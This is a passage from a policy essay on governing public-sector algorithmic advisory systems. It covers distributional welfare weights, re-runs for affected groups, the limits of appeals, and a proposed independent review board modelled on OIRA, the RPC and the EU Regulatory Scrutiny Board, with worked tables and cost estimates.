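A group can argue about weights much more effectively if it can see what they change. Suppose a city uses an advisory system to rank five climate projects that cost £500,000 each, and it can afford three. The city has declared an ε of 1.3. A tenants' association asks for a re-run at 1.5, and a business group asks for one with equal weights.

| Project | Gain to L households | Gain to H households | Value with equal weights | Value at ε = 1.3 | Value at ε = 1.5 |
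|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood barrier | £700,000 | £600,000 | £1.30m (funded) | £2.08m (funded) | £2.31m (funded) |
| Home insulation | £650,000 | £150,000 | £0.80m | £1.69m (funded) | £1.92m (funded) |
| Bus lanes | £400,000 | £1,050,000 | £1.45m (funded) | £1.60m (funded) | £1.70m |
| Cooling centres | £550,000 | £300,000 | £0.85m | £1.53m | £1.72m (funded) |
| Heat pump grants | £100,000 | £1,500,000 | £1.60m (funded) | £1.13m | £1.10m |

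Every version funds the flood barrier, so nobody needs to argue about its weights. The business group's version replaces home insulation with heat pump grants unless ε is above 0.82. The tenants' version replaces the bus lanes with cooling centres only if ε is above 1.46.

The tenants therefore have a weak case on the weights, but the re-run shows that they have a better one on the city's estimate of the gains. At the city's own ε of 1.3, the cooling centres would rank above the bus lanes if L households gained about £30,000 more than the city estimated, an increase of around 5%. If the city's estimate left out people who would avoid a hospital visit during a heatwave, the association could win by correcting it, without persuading anyone to change ε.

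None of the laws discussed above requires an agency to do such a re-run. The closest is the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016), which requires the state to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget-setting methods. A group with an expert could use these methods to do its own re-run, but few groups could afford the work. By 2016 the lawyers in the Idaho case had earned fees of $400,234, partly for investigating the tool.

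The agency should do the re-run itself and publish the result before committing any money. To keep requests manageable, it could run a fixed set of versions for everyone: equal weights, both ends of the permitted range for ε, and each disputed estimate at a higher and a lower value. If the adviser is a language model, the agency needs to run each version enough times to separate the effect of the weights from random variation. If the re-run changed which projects received money, the group would have a right to a written answer from the minister, though not to its preferred weights.

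### Where appeals fall short

Many people who could win never appeal. They may not understand the letter, may be too ill or busy, or may fear trouble with the agency. The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of a system's errors. In the earlier benefit example, the software wrongly stopped 1,200 claims in group A and 600 in group B. If 10% of the affected people in A and 30% of those in B appealed, the agency would receive 120 appeals from A and 180 from B. It might conclude that B had the bigger problem, although A had twice as many errors.

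The success rate of appeals can overstate or understate how often the original decisions were wrong, so measuring the error rate requires rechecking a random sample of all decisions. When Idaho still let people ask for a human to reconsider the tool's figure, 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up. People with a strong complaint were probably more likely to ask, so that figure probably overstates the share of all budgets that were too low. In South Africa, 99% of appeals were rejected, but this doesn't show that the first decisions were right, because applicants could not submit the evidence that would have proved those decisions wrong.

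A true but incomplete explanation can keep someone from finding the error in their case. Suppose a system flags any claim with 20 points or more. A claimant gets 12 points for a missing payslip, 11 for a new address and 6 for a new bank account, a total of 29. Without the payslip points the total would be 17, and without the address points it would be 18, so the agency could truthfully name either as the reason. If it names only the address, a claimant who really has moved may give up, even though the agency may have lost the payslip. The agency's letter should list every factor whose removal alone would have changed the result.

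A right of appeal may do less than agencies sometimes hope to make people comfortable with automated decisions. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports that the prospect of an appeal raised trust only slightly in the survey of British and American attitudes to AI in welfare. The appeal was hypothetical, and people might respond differently to one they had seen work. But a claimant who needs money this week has good reason to prefer a correct first decision to a chance to appeal a wrong one, so an agency can't use appeals to excuse a high error rate.

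Courts are also reluctant to choose weights. In Idaho, the judge refused to rule that every cut made for budgetary reasons was unlawful, because that would have meant telling the state to ignore its budget. Twala wrote that his court was not an expert in budgeting. This restraint is sensible because a judge hears about one programme, not the others that would lose money to pay for it. Judges are much more willing to ask for reasons. The South African government lost on the R624 limit largely because it said only that a higher limit was unaffordable, without showing what that would cost or how it had set the existing limit. An agency has a better chance of defending a weight if it has recorded why it chose that weight and what the alternatives would have changed.

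## Review by a body outside the agency

A court usually reviews an advisory system only after someone has lost money. A reviewer outside the agency could check the system before staff rely on it. Governments already have reviewers like this for cost-benefit analysis, and those reviewers' record shows which powers a reviewer of advisory systems would need.

### Three bodies that review cost-benefit analysis

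The best-known reviewers are the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the United States, the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) in Britain and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board in the EU.

| | OIRA | RPC | Regulatory Scrutiny Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or raise new legal or policy issues | Regulations with a large direct effect on business (over £10 million a year under the 2023 rules) | Commission proposals likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects |
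| Can it send work back? | Yes, with written reasons | Yes, but ministers can go ahead with a failing grade | Yes, though the Commission's leaders can override it |
| What it publishes | A list of rules under review, and its letters returning rules | Its opinions and ratings, and notices of missing analyses | Its opinions and an annual report |
| Whom it answers to | The president, through the White House budget office | The business department, which sponsors it | The Commission, although its members act independently |

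OIRA is part of OMB, the budget office that issued Circular A-4. According to Graham and Noe's *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (2026), it has 58 full-time staff and costs less than $10 million a year. Graham and Noe, who both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, calculate that improving a single $1 billion rule by 10% would pay for the office ten times over. President Biden doubled the $100 million threshold for review in 2023. President Trump restored it and extended OIRA's review to independent agencies that had been exempt. OIRA negotiates changes more often than it formally returns a rule, and a return can be political. In 2011, OIRA sent back a stricter ozone limit because President Obama had told it to.

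The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) rates each analysis as fit for purpose or not, and usually warns the department before giving a failing "red" rating. In the year to March 2025 it received 77 submissions and took an average of 24.5 days over each, according to its *Corporate Report*. It found 23 of them inadequate at first, and 20 of those passed after the department revised them. One red rating went to the Employment Rights Bill, which came from the RPC's own sponsor department. This is good evidence that the RPC is independent, but the bill still became law. The RPC also lists 11 bills and regulations that reached Parliament without a required analysis or opinion.

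The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has the strongest formal power. According to the European Commission, a proposal with an impact assessment needs a positive opinion from the board, with or without reservations, before the Commission can adopt it. After two negative opinions, only a vice-president can take the proposal further. The board's *Impact assessment report accompanying the proposal for an Industrial Accelerator Act* shows, for example, that it rejected the first version, then let a revised one proceed on condition that officials made further changes.

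The Commission can avoid this review by not writing an impact assessment. RegWatchEurope, a network of national review bodies, studied the first six "omnibus" packages that the Commission presented in 2025 to simplify EU law. The packages covered more than 50 regulations and directives, and none came with a Commission impact assessment.

Many advisory systems would escape review because OIRA and the RPC mainly review regulations. Neither would normally review software that a ministry used to divide its grants. British departments write business cases for major spending projects, and the government now publishes these consistently, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026). But the Treasury both oversees that process and controls public spending.

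### What 907 official analyses left out

All three governments have long encouraged their analysts to show who gains and who loses. Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026), in *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, checked whether the analysts did so. They collected 907 analyses of proposed policies from 2016 to 2020 and narrowed them down in two steps.

For the United States, they kept only analyses that put a money value on at least some benefits and some costs. For Britain and the EU, they searched for the words "distributional" or "equality". They then read the remaining documents for discussion of how a policy would affect a particular group of people, and didn't count a passing mention or a bare conclusion.

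| | United States | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 200 | 489 | 218 |
| Selected for closer reading | 54 (45 located) | 92 | 98 |
| Discussed effects on a group of people | 17 | 28 | 15 |
| Estimated a group's net benefit | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Used welfare weights | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Only three of the 907 analyses estimated whether a group's benefits would exceed its costs. One covered the introduction of an American rule on methane from oil and gas wells on tribal lands, and another covered the rule's withdrawal. The third was an EU analysis of limits on workers' exposure to carcinogens. Many more quantified only a group's benefits or only its costs. Of the 17 American analyses, 16 quantified some benefit or cost for a group, although this count includes groups such as small businesses.

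The five weighted analyses all came from one British department. Two covered discounts on energy bills for poorer households, two covered increases in the minimum wage, and one covered home energy efficiency. In the later analysis of the discounts, a pound for the poorest tenth of households counted 5.3 times and a pound for the richest tenth 0.3 times, but Cecot and colleagues found no analysis of who would pay. In the minimum wage analyses, the department weighted workers' gains but not employers' costs. It didn't state the weights it used in the energy efficiency analysis.

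This record is much thinner than American officials assumed. When OMB introduced income weights in 2023, it said Britain had used weighted analysis "for two decades".

The study mostly excludes public spending and taxation, where British analysts may use weights more often. The keyword search could have missed some analyses, though the researchers read 20 British ones it had skipped and found no breakdown by group. The scoring records whether an analysis contains a figure, not how good the figure is. The three regions' rates (9%, 6% and 7% of all analyses) can't be compared because the search methods and the policies that need analysis differ. Some policies also affect everyone in much the same way and may not need a breakdown.

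The researchers give several possible explanations. Analysts may lack data or assume the effects are small, and officials may see legal problems or disagree with the aim. Politicians may prefer not to publish a table that shows their own voters losing. Cecot and colleagues add that governments know little about one another's practice, as the American belief about Britain shows. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson (2025) finds that American agencies often ignore several requirements in their guidance, but can't say how far this reflects missing data, scarce time, disagreement or weak enforcement.

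Stronger encouragement doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Cecot and colleagues repeated their search for the first two years of the Biden administration, which had made equity a priority. Of the 21 analyses they found, eight (38%) discussed effects on a group of people, the same share as in the earlier period (17 of 45). Seven of the eight now discussed environmental justice, so the emphasis on equity did change what analysts wrote about, but none estimated a group's net benefit. The sample is small and ends before the 2023 guidance on weights.

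Under the older British framework, the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) could fail a department for poorly assessing the effects on small businesses. Under the current one, the rating depends on the reasons for acting, the options and the choice between them. Neither framework lists a missing estimate of the effects on poorer households as a ground for failure. Departments fixed nearly all the analyses that the RPC found inadequate, so they might also have produced tables of effects by group if the RPC could have failed them for leaving these out.

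### When the reviewer helps to write the analysis

In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to stop regulating greenhouse gas emissions from cars and trucks. According to *White House wrote half of EPA's cost-benefit analysis for climate rule rollback* (Chemnick, 2025), 30 of the 63 pages in the proposal's cost-benefit analysis came from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). These pages contained a proposed new method for counting benefits and costs. Emails and drafts from the review don't show who first wrote them. The author could have worked at OMB, elsewhere in the White House or outside the federal government.

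The White House wanted the repeal. OIRA, which reviews EPA's analyses, is part of OMB, so the office responsible for checking the method had also supplied it. Former EPA officials told Chemnick that this was unusual. Jason Schwartz, a lawyer at a New York University institute that studies regulation, said that White House offices had helped with drafts before, but imposing a method without the agreement of career staff was "highly irregular".

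Graham and Noe defend OIRA's closeness to the president. They argue that an agency committed to one mission can develop tunnel vision, and that OIRA can settle disputes between agencies and keep their actions in line with the president's priorities. These functions are useful, but they conflict with independent review whenever the president wants a particular answer. The same conflict would arise if a finance ministry reviewed an AI budget adviser whose weights it had chosen, or if a central digital office reviewed one it had built.

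The think tank Re:State wants to give Britain's regulatory watchdog, the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), stronger powers, according to Civil Service World's *Regulation 'too often the default response' to policy problems, report warns*. It also wants to move the RPC from the business department to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. The move might give the RPC more influence over departments, but it would also bring the committee closer to the prime minister.

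### Who else could review an advisory system

National audit offices are the best starting point for outside review because they report to parliaments, have legal rights to government records and already examine spending. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies. It checked who was responsible for each one, how the model and data worked, and whether privacy and computer security were adequate. Only three met all its basic requirements. The other six exposed the agencies to problems such as poor control over performance, bias or unauthorised access.

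Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2023 that DWP had only a limited ability to test its advances model for unfair effects. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which later criticised DWP, regularly calls senior officials to answer for the auditor's findings, as it did in a hearing on regulation and growth (Public Accounts Committee, 2026).

An audit office usually reviews spending after it has happened. If it approved AI systems in advance, it would later have to audit its own approvals. Britain's National Audit Office also may not question the merits of a policy, so it could check whether software applies the weights a minister chose, but not whether those weights are wise.

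Data protection authorities can order an organisation to stop processing personal data. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality data in childcare benefits. Equality bodies can investigate unequal treatment based on race, sex or disability. Both would be valuable partners, but neighbourhood rankings and unequal treatment based on income are largely outside their remits.

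Independent fiscal councils and legislative budget offices have economic models that the other candidates lack, and their estimates can expose a convenient assumption. The two British minimum wage analyses predicted almost no job losses, whereas the US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2019 that a $15 federal minimum would eliminate about 1.3 million jobs, as Cecot and colleagues recount. The policies differed, so the British department may have been right, but a reviewer should have asked it to show how the result would change if some jobs were lost. But fiscal councils seldom have experience testing software.

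No existing body can do all of this review, so a legislature could create a small board that reports to it and checks the largest systems before agencies use them. The fiscal council could estimate how much each group would gain, and the audit office could later check whether those gains occurred. The data protection and equality bodies would keep their powers to investigate.

### How the review would work

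Outside review should be required for systems in the top tier proposed earlier, which starts at £100 million a year or 100,000 people affected. An agency should count linked systems together, or it could avoid review by splitting one budget adviser into five. The legislature should decide how to update the £100 million figure. The American threshold of $100 million dates from the 1970s, and because of inflation it now covers smaller rules than it once did. Graham and Noe argue that a low threshold may still be worthwhile because better data and software have made analysis easier.

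The agency would submit its weighting statement, its test results and a table of gains and costs by group. The costs matter as much as the gains. Suppose a scheme gives 300 L households a £300 energy discount each and pays for it by charging £30 to each of the 3,000 households in a town, 2,500 of them L and 500 H.

| Group | Gain | Cost | Net gain | Net gain with weights (ε = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
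| L households | £90,000 | £75,000 | £15,000 | £36,900 |
| H households | £0 | £15,000 | −£15,000 | −£8,900 |
| Total | £90,000 | £90,000 | £0 | £28,000 |

If the agency weighted only the gains, as the British minimum wage analyses did, the scheme would appear to be worth £132,000, nearly five times its true value. Most of the charge falls on L households that get no discount. The board should not start a review until it has a complete table.

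The board could return a system that lacked evidence, failed its tests or didn't follow the declared weights, but it shouldn't return one because it disagreed with the minister's choice of ε. The EU's board similarly judges the evidence and leaves policy to the commissioners. After two returns, the minister could still deploy the system, which keeps the final decision with someone voters can remove, but would have to publish a signed explanation and send it to the legislature.

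Everyone should be able to see what changed during the review. The agency would publish the version it submitted, the final version and every substantial comment from the board or another part of government. It would also name the office that wrote each comment. The board could criticise a method but not draft one. Under these rules, readers of the EPA analysis would have known from the start which pages came from outside the agency.

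The last step is to compare the predicted effects with the actual ones, and British experience shows that departments easily fall behind on this. The law requires them to review many regulations within five years, and they get a reminder a year in advance. Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, reports that 40 of these reviews were overdue in November 2026, down from 47 in May. Gibson, who chairs the RPC, publishes each department's backlog and writes to its most senior official. The energy department has since cleared its backlog, but the Food Standards Agency had six overdue reviews in both May and November.

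Letters are a weak sanction, so permission to use an advisory system could instead expire after two years unless the agency has published the comparison. This would give the agency a reason to finish the comparison on time, but the board would need to allow a short extension if switching off the system would interrupt payments.

A comparison also has to be good enough to learn from. The quality of the European Commission's evaluations reached a record low in 2024, according to Regelrådet's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025). Many relied too heavily on the opinions of small, self-selected groups. The review board should therefore decide on the method and data before the system is used. For the grants adviser described earlier, that could mean recording heating bills and room temperatures in a random sample of L and H households, including some that received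 no insulation.

### How many reviewers it would take

The RPC's figures are a rough basis for estimating the new board's budget and staffing. In 2024–25 the RPC spent £1.54 million and had 15 staff, or about £20,000 and a fifth of a staff member's year for each of its 77 submissions. These averages overstate the resources used for a single review, because the staff also write guidance and train departments. But each of the new board's reviews would take longer, because it would have to run software, whereas the RPC reads documents.

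Suppose a national government has 60 systems in the top tier and reviews each one every two years. That makes 30 reviews a year, and major changes to systems between reviews might add another 15.

| Time per review, compared with the RPC | Staff needed for 45 reviews | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | 18 | £1.8 million |
| Four times as long | 35 | £3.6 million |
| Eight times as long | 70 | £7.2 million |

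Under the middle estimate, the body would be smaller than OIRA. If only half of the 60 systems moved £100 million a year each, £3.6 million would be about 0.12% of the money they moved. The number of systems is a guess, and few governments know how many they have. If the guess is wrong by a factor of two, every figure in the table would double or halve.

Retraining could overwhelm the board much faster. If all 60 systems changed every three months, a full review each time would mean 240 reviews a year. The agency should instead rerun a fixed set of test cases automatically after each change and send the results to the board. The board would do a full review only if the implicit weights or error rates had changed by more than an agreed amount.

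### Delay, skills and the comparison with humans

A review would slow agencies down. The RPC's average of 24.5 days is short compared with the years Amsterdam spent on Smart Check, but it would be too long after a flood or during a pandemic. The RPC gave urgent cases priority in 2024–25 and so finished only 83% of its opinions on time, against a target of 90%. In an emergency, an agency could use an unreviewed system for up to 90 days if it published a notice saying so. Without the time limit, agencies might declare emergencies to avoid review whenever a minister wanted a project finished quickly.

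Staff may be harder to find than money. Robinson points out that universities rarely teach cost-benefit analysis in any depth, and the Treasury found that British local and regional governments lack the analysts to write good business cases. Few existing analysts can also test a machine learning model. One national board would make better use of them than a reviewer in every ministry, and it could lend staff to cities. Robinson also recommends a central library of completed analyses. For advisory systems, the library could hold test cases and estimates of gains by group, so that a council buying a housing tool could reuse work done for an earlier buyer.

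Political control is a risk even for a board that reports to the legislature, because a governing party with a majority could appoint its friends. Long, staggered terms and a budget fixed for several years would help. Publishing the test cases and results would protect better, because a university or an opposition party could rerun the tests and show where the board went wrong.

Agencies may also complain that nobody tests human officials this way. They have a point, as Amsterdam's return to its caseworkers showed. A board that rejected any software with faults would protect bad manual systems. It should therefore have staff decide a sample of the same cases without the software, and approve the software if it is clearly fairer and more accurate than they are, even if it still has faults. Extra scrutiny of software is reasonable in one respect, because a faulty weight in a national system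 affects every case in the same direction, while caseworkers' mistakes vary from person to person.
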